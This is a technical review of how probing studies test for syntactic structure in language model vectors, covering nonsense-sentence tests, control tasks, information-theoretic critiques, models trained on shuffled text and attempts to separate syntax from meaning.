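A model's grammaticality judgements can show, without a probe, whether it handles nonsense less well. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller, 2025) tested six versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. Each prompt contained ten labelled examples and a new sentence for the model to classify as grammatical or ungrammatical. The ungrammatical sentences had their last two words swapped, as in "a woman reads chapter a" or, in the Jabberwocky version, "a wug ungos snorfle the".

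You can see that an English sentence can't end this way without knowing what a snorfle is. Yet average accuracy over the six models and three sentence types was about 84% in English and 66% in Jabberwocky, where guessing would give 50%. The largest model's accuracy fell from 96% to 70% on simple active sentences but only from 96% to 89% on passives. Among the Jabberwocky sentences, all six models did best on passives, perhaps because these keep more real words, such as "is" and "by".

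Since no probe was involved, the result suggests that the models themselves process pseudowords less well. Another possibility is that models lean towards answering "No" because "snorfle" isn't an English word, even if their vectors represent the sentence's structure correctly.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also looked for the neurons that most affected the answers. For each neuron, they estimated how much the gap between the "Yes" and "No" scores would change if the neuron took its value from the matching sentence with the opposite answer. They then compared the top 1% of neurons for ordinary grammar with the top 1% for artificial rules based on position, such as always inserting "doesn't" as the fifth word.

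The neurons that mattered for ordinary English grammar overlapped strongly with those for Jabberwocky sentences of the same types. Disabling the English neurons lowered accuracy on these Jabberwocky sentences significantly more than disabling the neurons for positional rules or the same number of random neurons. The models therefore seem to process these nonsense sentences with much the same neurons as English, but less accurately. However, every ungrammatical example of these types ended in swapped words, so some of the shared neurons may simply detect an article at the end of a sentence.

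In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) examined whether different models represent nonsense in similar ways. In each of 16 models, they averaged the word vectors of each sentence and measured the distance between every pair of sentences. They then correlated these distances across models. A high correlation means that sentences close together in one model tend to be close together in the other. They used 750 sentences and three altered versions of each: a shuffled list of its content words, a Jabberwocky sentence and a shuffled list of pseudowords.

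Natural sentences produced the most agreement. The average correlation was 0.38 for word lists, 0.34 for Jabberwocky and 0.31 for pseudoword lists. When only one noun, verb or adjective was replaced with a pseudoword, the average was about 0.48. Natural sentences also had a larger advantage in later layers than in the first, so the models' starting vectors aren't the only source of the disagreement.

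This fits the view that models produce less reliable vectors for Jabberwocky. But averaging a sentence's word vectors obscures its syntactic tree, and the distances between these averages may mostly reflect topic, which pseudowords remove. Two models could differ in which Jabberwocky sentences they place close together and still represent each sentence's structure correctly. The differences between the three kinds of degraded text were also smaller on a set of sentences written by people for an earlier study.

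Arps and Kallmeyer measured perplexity on nonsense made of real words. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. In every language and model they tested, at least three quarters of the SPUD sentences had a higher perplexity than their originals. But higher perplexity does not reliably come with a larger drop in the probe's score. In English, perplexity increased more for RoBERTa than for GPT-2, but GPT-2's LAS fell slightly more. This comparison is rough because masked and autoregressive models need different versions of the measure, but it agrees with the finding that a word's predictability hardly affects probes on ordinary text.

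Differences in loss by link direction suggest that poorer vectors account for some of the loss in autoregressive models. In Arabic, mGPT, which cannot use later words, lost 15.6 points of UAS on links where the dependent comes before its head and 6.6 where the head comes first. Multilingual BERT lost 8.8 and 4.3. In all five languages, the loss on dependent-first links was larger relative to the loss on head-first links in mGPT than in multilingual BERT, although mGPT's two losses in English were almost equal.

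### Pseudowords compared with real words

The different kinds of nonsense remove different information:

| | Pseudowords | Real words matched only for part of speech | SPUD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word class | Only from endings and context | Known from the word | Known from the word |
| A verb's usual arguments | Unknown | Often violated | Mostly respected |
| The word's usual role, such as subject | Unknown | Often violated | Preserved |
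| Division into pieces | Usually more pieces than real words | Normal | Normal |
| Fit between content words | Absent | Mostly lost | Mostly lost |

*Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of how dividing a word into pieces can preserve or hide its ending. GPT-4o divides the Italian pseudoword *mesetta* into *mes* and *etta*, which happens to isolate a real diminutive suffix. It divides *silargloipe* into *sil*, *arg*, *lo* and *ipe*, none of which is a useful unit of Italian. The paper also cites earlier work in which a model treated the French verb form *entrons* as unlike *portons* and *sortons*. All three end in *-ons*, but in *entrons* the ending is hidden inside the piece *rons*. Endings are among the few remaining signs of grammar in a Jabberwocky sentence, so the model loses syntactic information when one is hidden.

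Chen and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on two Italian experiments that earlier researchers had run with 60 people each. In one, participants saw a real word and chose which of two pseudowords was closer to it in meaning. In the other, they saw a pseudoword and chose between two real words. Neither task has a correct answer, so the researchers measured how often each model agreed with individual people.

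When both options were pseudowords, the models' agreement with people ranged from 48.5% to 58.8%, and only one model exceeded chance, under one of two prompts. FastText vectors, which are based on spelling, agreed with people 66.3% of the time. When the options were real words, four of the five models exceeded chance under at least one prompt. The best reached 59.7%, about the same as FastText's 58.1%.

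People detect traces of meaning in pseudowords, but these models detect few, so the pseudowords in Jabberwocky tests probably do remove most word meaning for a model. Chen and colleagues suggest that this may be because the models divide pseudowords into pieces. If so, the same division may also hide grammatical endings. The experiments measured judgements of meaning, so they cannot show how much grammar the models lose.

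The splitting also complicates the comparison with one of Hall Maudslay and Cotterell's baselines. Their FastText vectors cover every fragment of a pseudoword, including its ending, while BERT uses only one division of the word into pieces. If splitting hides endings from BERT, BERT's lead over this baseline on Jabberwocky sentences would have been larger with pseudowords that split more naturally.

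### Verbs and their arguments

A verb's arguments are the phrases that complete it, such as its subject and object. "Dine", "eat" and "devour" describe similar events, but "dine" takes no object, "eat" may take one and "devour" needs one. Meaning alone does not predict these differences, so grammarians treat them as part of syntax, but meaning clearly has an influence. For example, "give" takes two objects because giving involves a thing and someone who receives it.

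These patterns can determine the shape of a tree. In "She put the book on the table", the phrase "on the table" attaches to "put", because "put" requires a place. In "She read the book on the table", it more naturally attaches to "book". In "She plidded the book on the table", nobody can tell which word it attaches to. A probe that did worse on this last sentence would have lost the information that "put" requires a place, and linguists could reasonably call that information syntactic, semantic or both.

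Jabberwocky tests remove some syntax along with meaning, whereas SPUD treats verb patterns as syntax and tries to preserve them. The two tests would therefore produce different drops in score even for a probe that used no aspect of meaning beyond these patterns. A linguist who regards argument structure as meaning could object that SPUD leaves much of the meaning in place. It replaces verbs less often than any other type of word it targets in all five languages, from 46% of them in Russian to 66% in Arabic.

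SPUD also preserves these patterns only roughly. It records which relations a verb has occurred with, but not whether the verb requires them. "Read" can replace "put" if it has occurred elsewhere with an object and a phrase of place or time. SPUD does not match prepositions either, because in Universal Dependencies a preposition depends on its noun, not the verb. "They arrived at noon" could therefore become "They relied at noon".

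### The cost of bad grammar

When Arps and Kallmeyer matched words only for part of speech, verbs could enter sentences that didn't suit them. Multilingual BERT then did worse than on SPUD both at naming relations and at finding heads:

| | Ordinary text | SPUD | Part of speech only |
|---|---|---|---|
| English labels | 87.1 | 84.8 | 81.7 |
| English heads (UAS) | 74.2 | 70.4 | 66.0 |
| German labels | 92.7 | 91.0 | 90.1 |
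| German heads (UAS) | 84.4 | 81.0 | 79.7 |

The simpler version introduces more grammatical errors, which are the obvious explanation for the extra loss, and it also places words in roles they rarely have, for example by making a typical object the subject. A probe that had learned each word's usual role would score lower on these sentences even if they were grammatical. The simpler version's looser rule probably also replaces more verbs. The extra loss is therefore an upper estimate of the drop caused by the additional grammatical errors.

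The smaller extra loss in German is harder to explain. Arps and Kallmeyer attribute it to word order, which is a stronger guide to a word's role in English than in German. But both kinds of nonsense keep the original word order, which should have limited the loss in English. Treebank size may matter more. The German probe learned from about 2.75 million tokens and the English one from 205,000, so the German probe may depend less on individual words.

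La Malfa and colleagues found that disrupting syntax lowered the probe's score only slightly more than substituting near-synonyms did. In a second version of their test, they used GPT-2 to choose replacements from the context, which changed the sentences' trees more than near-synonyms did. With two words changed, UUAS for the same layer of BERT fell by 29.9 points, compared with 28.1 for near-synonyms. The near-synonyms may already have caused most of the drop that is possible for this kind of probe.

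### Drops on different scales

The perceptron probe lost an average of 15.4 UUAS points on Jabberwocky sentences, and DepProbe lost 4.1 points of English LAS on SPUD. The difference between these losses is meaningless as a comparison of pseudowords with real-word nonsense, because the two experiments used different models, probes and metrics, and replaced different proportions of the words.

The size of the drop can depend heavily on the metric. In La Malfa and colleagues' experiment, near-synonyms lowered BERT's UUAS by 28 points but lowered the rank correlation between predicted and true distances by only 0.0035. Changing which words are directly linked can leave the overall ranking of distances almost intact. The researchers illustrate this with two clearly different four-word trees whose distances still have a correlation of 0.65, and conclude that the correlation is a poor measure of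 robustness. They also padded short sentences to 20 words, which would have kept the correlation high if the padding counted towards it.

The results of Hall Maudslay and Cotterell have the same problem because they used a different metric for each of their two probes. The perceptron probe's drop in score may look larger because that probe depends more on meaning, or because UUAS is more sensitive to the same damage.

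### An experiment to separate the explanations

Separating the possible causes would require an experiment that keeps the model, probe, metric and original sentences the same and changes only the words. Researchers would prepare five versions of a treebank:

- the original sentences
- sensible rewrites, in which other words that fit replace the content words, such as "I liked your lectures very much" for "I enjoyed your presentations very much"
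- real-word nonsense that speakers have judged grammatical
- real-word nonsense matched only for part of speech
- sentences with pseudowords

Researchers would train one probe on each of the five versions and test every probe on all five. Annotators would also parse the nonsense without seeing the originals, and the score would count only the links the annotators could still identify. This would exclude cases like "with soap", where the correct link depends on meaning that the nonsense has lost.

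If the probe trained on ordinary text lost as much on sensible rewrites as on grammatical nonsense, unfamiliar vectors would be the likely cause. If it lost points only on nonsense, and a probe trained on nonsense recovered them, the ordinary probe had probably relied on meaning. Annotators could still find the links in the nonsense, so if retraining didn't recover the points, the tree would be less accessible in the model's vectors. Comparing scores on the two kinds of real-word nonsense would indicate how much bad grammar lowers the score, provided that both kinds replaced the same share of words and kept words in their usual roles.

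The pseudoword version needs a further control because it changes both the meaning of the sentence and how its words are split into pieces. Researchers could split ordinary words into as many pieces as the pseudowords, so that the model received "presentations" in three or four pieces. The sentence's meaning and grammar would stay the same, so any drop in the probe's score would come from the splitting.

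## What besides meaning raises a probe's score

Even when a sentence has no meaning, a probe can draw on more than syntax. Most links in English join words that are close together, so a probe can find many of them from position alone. Single words also give clues, since "the" nearly always depends on a noun soon after it. A probe trained on thousands of annotated trees may also learn things about English that the language model's vectors do not supply.

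### Control tasks and selectivity

To measure how much a probe can learn by itself, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) pairs each linguistic task with a control task that has random answers. Each word in the vocabulary has one randomly drawn answer, which stays the same in every sentence, so a probe can solve the control task only by recognising each word and memorising its answer.

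When the linguistic task is to find each word's head, the control task randomly assigns every word one of three rules: it attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. Grammar therefore doesn't help predict the answers. Suppose "ideas" is assigned the first word and "green" the last. In "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously", the correct answer is then "colourless" for "ideas" and "furiously" for "green". In "My ideas changed", "ideas" keeps the same rule and attaches to "my".

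A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first contextual layer of ELMo, using the Penn Treebank:

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Head of each word | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
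| Head of each word | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

For parts of speech, the hidden layer adds 0.1 points of accuracy but greatly increases the probe's capacity to memorise. Making that layer much smaller cut the control score to 80.6 and left the real score at 97.2. The bilinear probe, which compares two word vectors through a single matrix, is the most similar of these to the structural probe, and it still learned most of the random rules. So a linear form does not by itself prevent memorising. But a high control score shows only that a probe could have memorised words, not how much memorising contributed to its real score.

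Selectivity can also show a difference between trained and untrained vectors that accuracy misses. A hidden-layer probe scored 97.0 on parts of speech with ELMo's second layer and 97.1 with an untrained network of the same kind, but its selectivity was 8.8 with the trained layer and 1.6 with the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang infer that, with the untrained vectors, the probe relied much more on recognising words.

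In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object that control tasks are not much like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it has the same label in every sentence, so a lookup table can correctly label every word that appeared in the training data. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at memorising, although learning a language involves a lot of memorising.

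*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that the vectors contribute nothing to a random task. Its own method scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech labels, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another of its experiments suggested the opposite. The objection seems right, because vectors that clearly identify their word make any label easier to memorise. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the vectors.

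Researchers still use the method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November survey, presents selectivity as the answer to doubts about probe accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B that predict whether an internal state from a model's written reasoning will help the model solve a task. States from earlier positions help more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the control tasks therefore shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. A similar control for syntax would give each sentence the tree of another sentence of the same length. The Majority baseline on the Jabberwocky corpus, which predicts a typical tree for each length, is similar.

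### Repeated words in probing data

Control tasks measure what a probe could memorise. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined how much memorisation can raise scores on the usual test sets. In edge probing, a classifier receives the vector of a word or phrase, or of a pair of them, and predicts a label. They checked 17 edge probing datasets for test items that also occur in the training data with only one label. By their count, repeating that label gives the correct answer for 97% of the part-of-speech items from the Penn Treebank.

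They then removed these items and compared BERT with a copy that had random weights. The table shows a linear classifier's accuracy on the English Web Treebank:

| Task | Solvable by repetition (%) | Trained BERT, after removal | Random BERT, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 89.7 | 79.7 | 25.9 |
| Relation label of a linked pair | 38.0 | 69.4 | 32.6 |
| Whether two words are linked | 42.4 | 66.5 | 62.7 |

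On the first two tasks the random model relied heavily on repetition, and removing the repeated items exposed a wide gap between the models. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that biased test data largely explain why random models had often seemed as good as trained ones.

The last row, the task closest to recovering a tree, is an exception. The design of the classifier may explain why. Ray Choudhury and Kalra average the vectors of the two words, so a linear classifier can only score each word separately and add the scores. It cannot test whether the words belong together. A hidden layer allows some comparison, and with one, the gap grew to 79.3 against 72.7. The structural probe uses the difference between two vectors, and Chi and colleagues found with multilingual BERT that random weights lower its score far more.

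### Can vectors contain more syntax than the sentence?

Pimentel and colleagues also made a more basic objection to probing. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence alone, so any information the vectors contain about the tree must already be in the sentence.

They state this in terms of mutual information. Let T be the property to predict, such as a word's relation label, and R the vectors. Then

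I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before one sees the vectors, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, both in bits. A probe's average loss on new data estimates H(T | R) and in expectation can only overestimate it, because a probe may fail to use some of the information. The most accurate probe therefore gives the closest estimate. This is why Pimentel and colleagues recommend powerful probes and see no difference between a probe that finds the structure and one that learns the task.

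The proof that BERT adds nothing takes two steps. Processing data cannot create information about T, so for a sentence S

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S))

If no two sentences produce exactly the same vectors, one could in principle recover the sentence from its vectors. Recovering the sentence is a kind of processing, so the inequality also holds in the other direction and the two quantities are equal. The assumption is mild, since two long lists of real numbers are extremely unlikely to match exactly.

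Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with FastText's fixed word vectors. For English relation labels, the initial uncertainty was 4.48 bits. The best probe on BERT left 0.45 bits and the best probe on FastText left 1.00, so context contributed 0.55 bits, or 12% of the total. This was the largest gain among the eleven languages tested. But the probes were given each word and its head, and only had to name the relation between them. Finding the head depends much more on context, so the 12% probably understates what BERT contributes to recovering a tree.

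If "BERT's vectors contain parse trees" means only that the information is there, then the sentence's own letters contain parse trees too. The theorem's proof also covers a BERT with random weights, whose vectors are just as unlikely to coincide. A structural probe still recovers far more links from the trained model, and the theorem rules out a difference in the amount of information as the explanation.

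The usual reply is that probes measure how easily the information can be extracted. Pimentel and colleagues accept this as a reasonable aim but point out that nobody had defined ease precisely. They add that counting a probe's layers is not an adequate measure, because a single hidden layer can approximate any function if it is wide enough. Their results show why a definition is needed. BERT appeared to hold less information than FastText about parts of speech in Basque, Finnish and several other languages, which their theory rules out. The probes had not learned to extract the information from the available data.

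Voita and Titov proposed one measure in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). It combines how well a probe predicts the labels with how complex the probe has to be, so vectors score well if a simple probe can predict the labels accurately. Ray Choudhury and Kalra doubt that large datasets need this measure, because removing repeated items also separated trained from random models on most tasks.

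Ease of extraction is the better account of what the structural probe tests. Hewitt and Manning's distance hypothesis is a claim about how the vectors are arranged, and it can be false even if all the information is present. The drawback of measuring ease of extraction is that every result is relative to a type of probe and an amount of training data. Neither ease of extraction nor the amount of information separates syntax from meaning. Knowing that shirts have pockets reduces uncertainty about the tree, so this knowledge counts as information, and it may also be easy to extract. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, two of Pimentel's co-authors, took up that problem a year later with the Jabberwocky corpus.

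### Distance, depth and predictability

Position may help a probe more than any other cue besides meaning. Diego-Simón and colleagues trained structural probes and Polar Probes, which also recover labels and directions, on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. All the training sentences came from the English Web Treebank. The tests used other sentences from the treebank and 80,000 that the researchers generated from small grammars, mostly of three types:

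- **Prepositional phrases:** "The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves"
- **Centre embedding:** "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves"
- **Right branching:** "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves"

Each type has one to three levels of nesting. Another set of simple sentences has adverbs between the subject and the verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", which adds distance without adding another noun.

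In these simple sentences, a distance of three words lowered accuracy on the subject-verb link by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Polar Probe's accuracy fell more slowly with distance than the structural probe's. In the treebank, accuracy also fell with the depth of the head. When the head was ten links below the root, the probes did about as well as a spanning tree built from the raw vectors with no trained map.

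Deep links are often long too, so the generated sentences help to separate the effects of depth and distance. In centre embedding, the innermost subject and verb are always neighbours, but accuracy on this pair fell as the nesting increased, so depth matters even when distance is constant. Distance had the stronger effect, since within a single sentence of this type the probes recovered the inner pairs better than the outer ones, which are less deep but further apart.

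The probes also made errors when another noun came between the subject and the verb. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the Polar Probe tended to link the verb to both nouns, and wrong parses outnumbered correct ones. BERT-large, which can use later words, did somewhat better than the autoregressive models. Diego-Simón and colleagues found more errors when the subject and the nearby noun had the same number, so the agreement examples in Hewitt's explainer, which have plural nouns after a singular subject, are the easier case. The probes respond to agreement, which is a grammatical cue, but when agreement doesn't distinguish the nouns, they often link the verb to the nearer one.

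Meaning does little to identify the subject in these sentences. In "some neighbours by some boys rest", neighbours and boys are equally likely to rest, so a reader finds the subject from the grammar. A probe that often fails to do so has probably been relying on how close words are to each other in ordinary text too. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the training data encourage this, since a large share of treebank links join adjacent words. They also mention that the models may encode syntax incompletely or in a form that a linear map distorts.

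A direct check for this bias is to compare a probe's trees with the chain that links each word to the next. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) made this comparison for models trained on audio. After enough training, the trees from every speech model matched the true parse better than the chain. The trees from a model trained on sounds other than speech matched the chain better than the true parse.

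Predictability, unlike distance and depth, made little difference to the probe's score. This makes it less likely that probes do worse on nonsense sentences merely because the words are unexpected. But the treebank doesn't test this fully, because its surprising words usually appear among ordinary ones. In a nonsense sentence, most of the content words are surprising, so the model computes every vector from an odd context.

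### Which relations a probe recovers

In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, the August 2026 study of five models, the best and worst relations for BERT-base included these:

| Relation | Example | Result | Links in training data | Distance that covers 90% of links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expression | "as well as" | Among the best | 1,393 | 1 |
| Passive auxiliary | "was eaten" | Among the best | 7,448 | 2 |
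| Expletive | "there is" | Among the best | 855 | 4 |
| Adverbial clause | "left because it rained" | Among the worst | 6,210 | 17 |
| Parataxis | "hurry up: we're late" | Among the worst | 1,643 | 17 |

The probe was best at recovering relations that involve a small set of words in a fixed arrangement, such as expletives. It was worst at those that connect whole clauses, such as parataxis, where two clauses stand side by side without a conjunction. Frequency does not explain this pattern, since the probe saw nearly twice as many examples of parataxis as of expletives. The probe also recovered objects better than subjects, which tend to be further from their verbs.

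In all five models, accuracy averaged over relations drops steeply over the first few words of distance and then levels off. Some relations don't follow this curve. When a clause is the object of a verb, as in "I think he needs cookies", accuracy hardly changes with distance.

The study then fitted a regression to predict BERT's accuracy on each of 42 relations:

accuracy = 1.045 − 0.252 *m* + 0.163 *s* − 0.082 *H*

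Here *m* is the average logarithm of the distance between the linked words, *s* is the standard deviation of that logarithm, and *H* measures how varied the relation's heads are. If the logarithms are natural, as in the study's formula for the effect of distance, doubling every distance in a relation lowers the predicted accuracy by about 17 percentage points. The coefficient of *s* is positive because, for a given average, a wider spread goes with more short links. The three quantities account for 74% of the variation between relations.

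### The variety of head words

Ordinary entropy would measure variety by how evenly a relation's uses are spread over different heads. The study adjusts it for similarity between words:

*H* = −Σ<sub>x</sub> *p*(*x*) log₂ Σ<sub>y</sub> *Z*<sub>xy</sub> *p*(*y*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the share of the relation's links that have *x* as their head. *Z*<sub>xy</sub> is the cosine similarity of the FastText vectors for *x* and *y*, with negative values set to zero. Suppose a relation has two heads, each in half of its links. If their similarity is 0, the inner sum is 0.5 for each word and *H* is 1 bit. If their similarity is 0.8, as it might be for "sleep" and "doze", the inner sum is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9 and *H* is 0.15 bits. Ordinary entropy would be 1 bit in both cases.

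Each additional bit lowers the predicted accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. For the other four models, the drops are between 5.6 and 7.6 points, all statistically significant. The result for BERT barely changed when the researchers measured similarity with BERT's own vectors. The variety of the dependents had no comparable effect.

For a grammarian, "subject of" is the same relation whether the verb is "sleep", "corrode" or "invoice". If a model's vectors encoded the relation in that abstract way, a probe should find the link equally well whatever the verb, and a wide range of heads would not lower its accuracy. The study treats the loss of accuracy as a measure of the limits of abstraction in language models. It conjectures that attention has more difficulty linking dependents to their heads when the heads lie in many different directions in the vector space.

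The evidence fits that reading but doesn't establish it. Some relations have varied heads because they attach to several word classes. A conjunction, for example, can join nouns, verbs or adjectives, which have dissimilar vectors. The measure may therefore partly reflect grammatical variety, which would make it weaker evidence of dependence on individual words. The probe also uses a single linear map for all relations, so the difficulty could come from fitting that map. Testing one relation with a narrow and a wide range of verbs, at the same distances, would be more decisive than comparing 42 relations that differ in many ways.

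### Models trained on shuffled text

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, trained versions of RoBERTa on text that lacked normal word order. For one version they moved every word to a different position within its sentence, which preserves the information about which words occur together. For another they drew words at random according to their frequency, which removes that information too. They then gave the models ordinary sentences and trained two kinds of parsing probe on the vectors. They also tested whether the models preferred the correct form of a verb, without any probe:

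| RoBERTa's training text | Parser-like probe (UAS) | Linear probe (UAS) | Verb agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.0 | 66.5 | 91.2 |
| Shuffled within sentences | 79.4 | 57.2 | 59.0 |
| Random words by frequency | 80.1 | 57.3 | 65.4 |

UAS is the percentage of words assigned the right head, measured here on the Penn Treebank. The last row is the clearest evidence in this debate that a probe does some of the learning itself. The model was never trained on a sentence, yet the parser-like probe found the right head for 80% of words. The vectors still indicate each word's identity and position, and the probe learned much of what else it needed from nearly 40,000 annotated sentences. The agreement test, where guessing gives 50%, revealed a weakness that barely showed in the probes' scores.

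In the August 2026 study, the structural probe reached a UUAS of at most 9.3% on the model trained on shuffled sentences, compared with 81.5% on BERT-base. The effect of distance disappeared, and the effect of varied heads became small and changed sign. The study presents this as evidence that both effects come from what a model learns from ordered text, not from the treebank or the scoring.

However, the score is suspiciously low. A random tree for a 20-word sentence gets 10% of its links right on average. Hewitt and Manning's probe scored 26.8% on ELMo's context-free vectors, and Sinha and colleagues' linear probe reached 57% on the same kind of shuffled model. Training without word order can hardly explain why the score is no better than chance at every layer, including the starting vectors. One possible cause is a fault in fitting the probe or in matching tokens to words. If the recovered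 trees are close to random, accuracy cannot depend much on distance or on heads, so we can learn little from the comparison about where those effects come from.

The shuffled model does contain word-order information that a probe could use. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, trained a linear classifier to tell which of two words came first in a normal sentence. With 10,000 training examples, it was right 72% of the time on the shuffled model and 80% on the normal one, but only 50% on a model without position information. The researchers attribute part of this to how the text was shuffled. Sinha and colleagues moved whole words before splitting them into pieces, so the pieces of each word stayed together in the right order, and the model could learn what it means for two tokens to be adjacent. Short sentences also keep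 some of their original word pairs by chance.

Ravishankar and colleagues then scored a bilinear probe separately for links of different lengths. The shuffled model scored closest to the normal one on links between adjacent words and fell further behind on longer links. Because adjacent links are so common, averaging over all lengths makes the two models look more alike than they are.

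## Whether syntax and meaning are separable inside the model

A probe that does worse on nonsense sentences may be using both syntax and meaning to find links between words. It doesn't follow that the two are inseparable in the language model's vectors, which would mean that no probe could read one without the other.

### A mixed probe and a mixed representation

Suppose a model describes each pair of words with two numbers. The first is positive if grammar links the words and negative if it doesn't. The second is positive if their meanings fit together and negative if they clash. The model keeps the two properties on separate axes. We then train a linear classifier to separate linked from unlinked pairs, using four examples:

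| Pair | Grammar | Fit of meanings |
|---|---|---|
| A (linked) | 1 | 1 |
| B (linked) | 3 | −1 |
| C (unlinked) | −1 | −1 |
| D (unlinked) | −3 | 1 |

The first number is enough to classify every pair correctly. The second is useless as a guide, since it is positive for one linked pair and one unlinked pair. But classifiers are commonly trained to find the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. If the classifier uses grammar alone, the closest pairs, A and C, are 1 unit from the boundary. If it gives both numbers equal weight, all four pairs are √2 (about 1.41) units from the boundary, so this training method produces a classifier that uses both.

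A linked pair from a nonsense sentence might have a grammar value of 1 and a meaning value of −2, because the meanings clash badly. The classifier's score is then (1 − 2)/√2, or about −0.71, so it wrongly treats the pair as unlinked. The grammar value is still present, so a classifier that used only the first axis would get the answer right.

In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved a general version of this. Even if one group of features separates the classes perfectly, a classifier that maximizes the gap between them also uses a second group whenever that group separates the examples closest to the boundary. Training with the usual logistic loss leads to the same classifier under mild conditions. The proof doesn't cover the structural probe, which fits distances instead of maximizing a gap. But in ordinary text, grammatically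 linked words are usually related in meaning too, so the structural probe could easily learn a similar mixture.

Suppose the model used a mixed representation that stored only the sum of the two numbers. The linked nonsense pair (1, −2) and an unlinked pair (−2, 1) would both be stored as −1, so no probe could tell them apart.

Two properties may also have different directions that are not at right angles. A linear probe can still read each property separately, but deleting one direction also deletes part of the other. "Separable" can therefore mean that a probe can read syntax without meaning, or that either can be removed while leaving the other intact. Arps and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary text and on nonsense rely on largely different neurons, but this does not settle whether syntax and meaning are separable, because so much information is duplicated across neurons.

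### Separating a word's role from its identity

One way to avoid a mixed probe is to train it on sentences that have the same structure but different words. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Distillation of Syntactic Information from Contextualized Word Representations*, did this without a treebank. They took 150,000 Wikipedia sentences and used BERT to make six variants of each, replacing the content words one at a time from left to right. Each new word came from BERT's 30 most likely predictions and had the same part of speech as the word it replaced. For example, "When a train ticket is purchased, a contract is established" became "When a winning bid is announced, a winner is created".

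They then trained a linear map that reduces each word's vector in ELMo, the 2018 recurrent model, from 2,048 numbers to 75. The map is trained to make the difference between the mapped vectors for "ticket" and "contract" in the first sentence point the same way as the difference between "bid" and "winner" in the second, and away from the most similar difference in a sentence with another structure. It therefore has to keep what corresponding words share and discard what is specific to each word.

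To test the map, Ravfogel and colleagues took 400,000 content words from new, unmodified sentences and looked up each word's nearest neighbour before and after the map:

| Property shared with the nearest neighbour | ELMo (%) | After the map (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | 73.6 | 28.4 |
| Same relation to its head | 58.0 | 69.9 |
| Heads have the same relation to their own heads | 47.3 | 60.3 |
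| Same path of phrases up to the root | 16.6 | 25.3 |

Before the map, the nearest neighbour of "director" in a sentence about a mint's director was "director" in a sentence about an angry one. After the map, it was "mother" in a sentence that, like the one about the mint, began with a possessive and then said who the person was. A map trained the same way on an ELMo with random weights matched relations only 46.1% of the time, worse than unmapped ELMo, so the improvement depends on what ELMo learned and not just on the training method.

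With only 50 to 500 annotated sentences for training, a parser that used the mapped vectors also did better than one that used the full ELMo vectors.

"Separable" here means that a linear map can weaken information about a word's identity while strengthening information about its role. This is less than separating syntax from meaning. BERT's replacements suited the sentence, so linked words usually still made sense together, and the map did not have to remove information about how well they fit. That information could help a probe attach "with pockets" to "shirt". The substitution also relies on what BERT has learned about which words can fill a position, and Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss finer differences in structure.

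### Subtracting a structure or a meaning

In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) tested the stronger kind of separability by removing one property and measuring the other. Their main model was DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters). They represented whole sentences rather than words, either by joining the vectors of a sentence's last few tokens end to end or by averaging them.

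Language models generated about 2,000 English sentences of six to ten words, covering 96 sequences of parts of speech. Each sentence had three kinds of partner:

- **Sentences with the same structure.** "We must carefully observe the rules" has the same sequence of parts of speech as "We can barely see the stars" but an unrelated meaning.
- **A paraphrase** with a different structure, such as "The rules must be followed with care".
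- **Translations** into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish.

The average vector of the sentences with the same structure should retain that structure, while their different meanings largely cancel out. The average of the six translations should likewise retain the meaning. Acevedo and colleagues call these averages the syntactic and semantic centroids. To remove a centroid **S** from a sentence vector **X**, they subtracted the part of **X** that points in the direction of **S**:

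**X** − (**X**·**S** / |**S**|²) **S**

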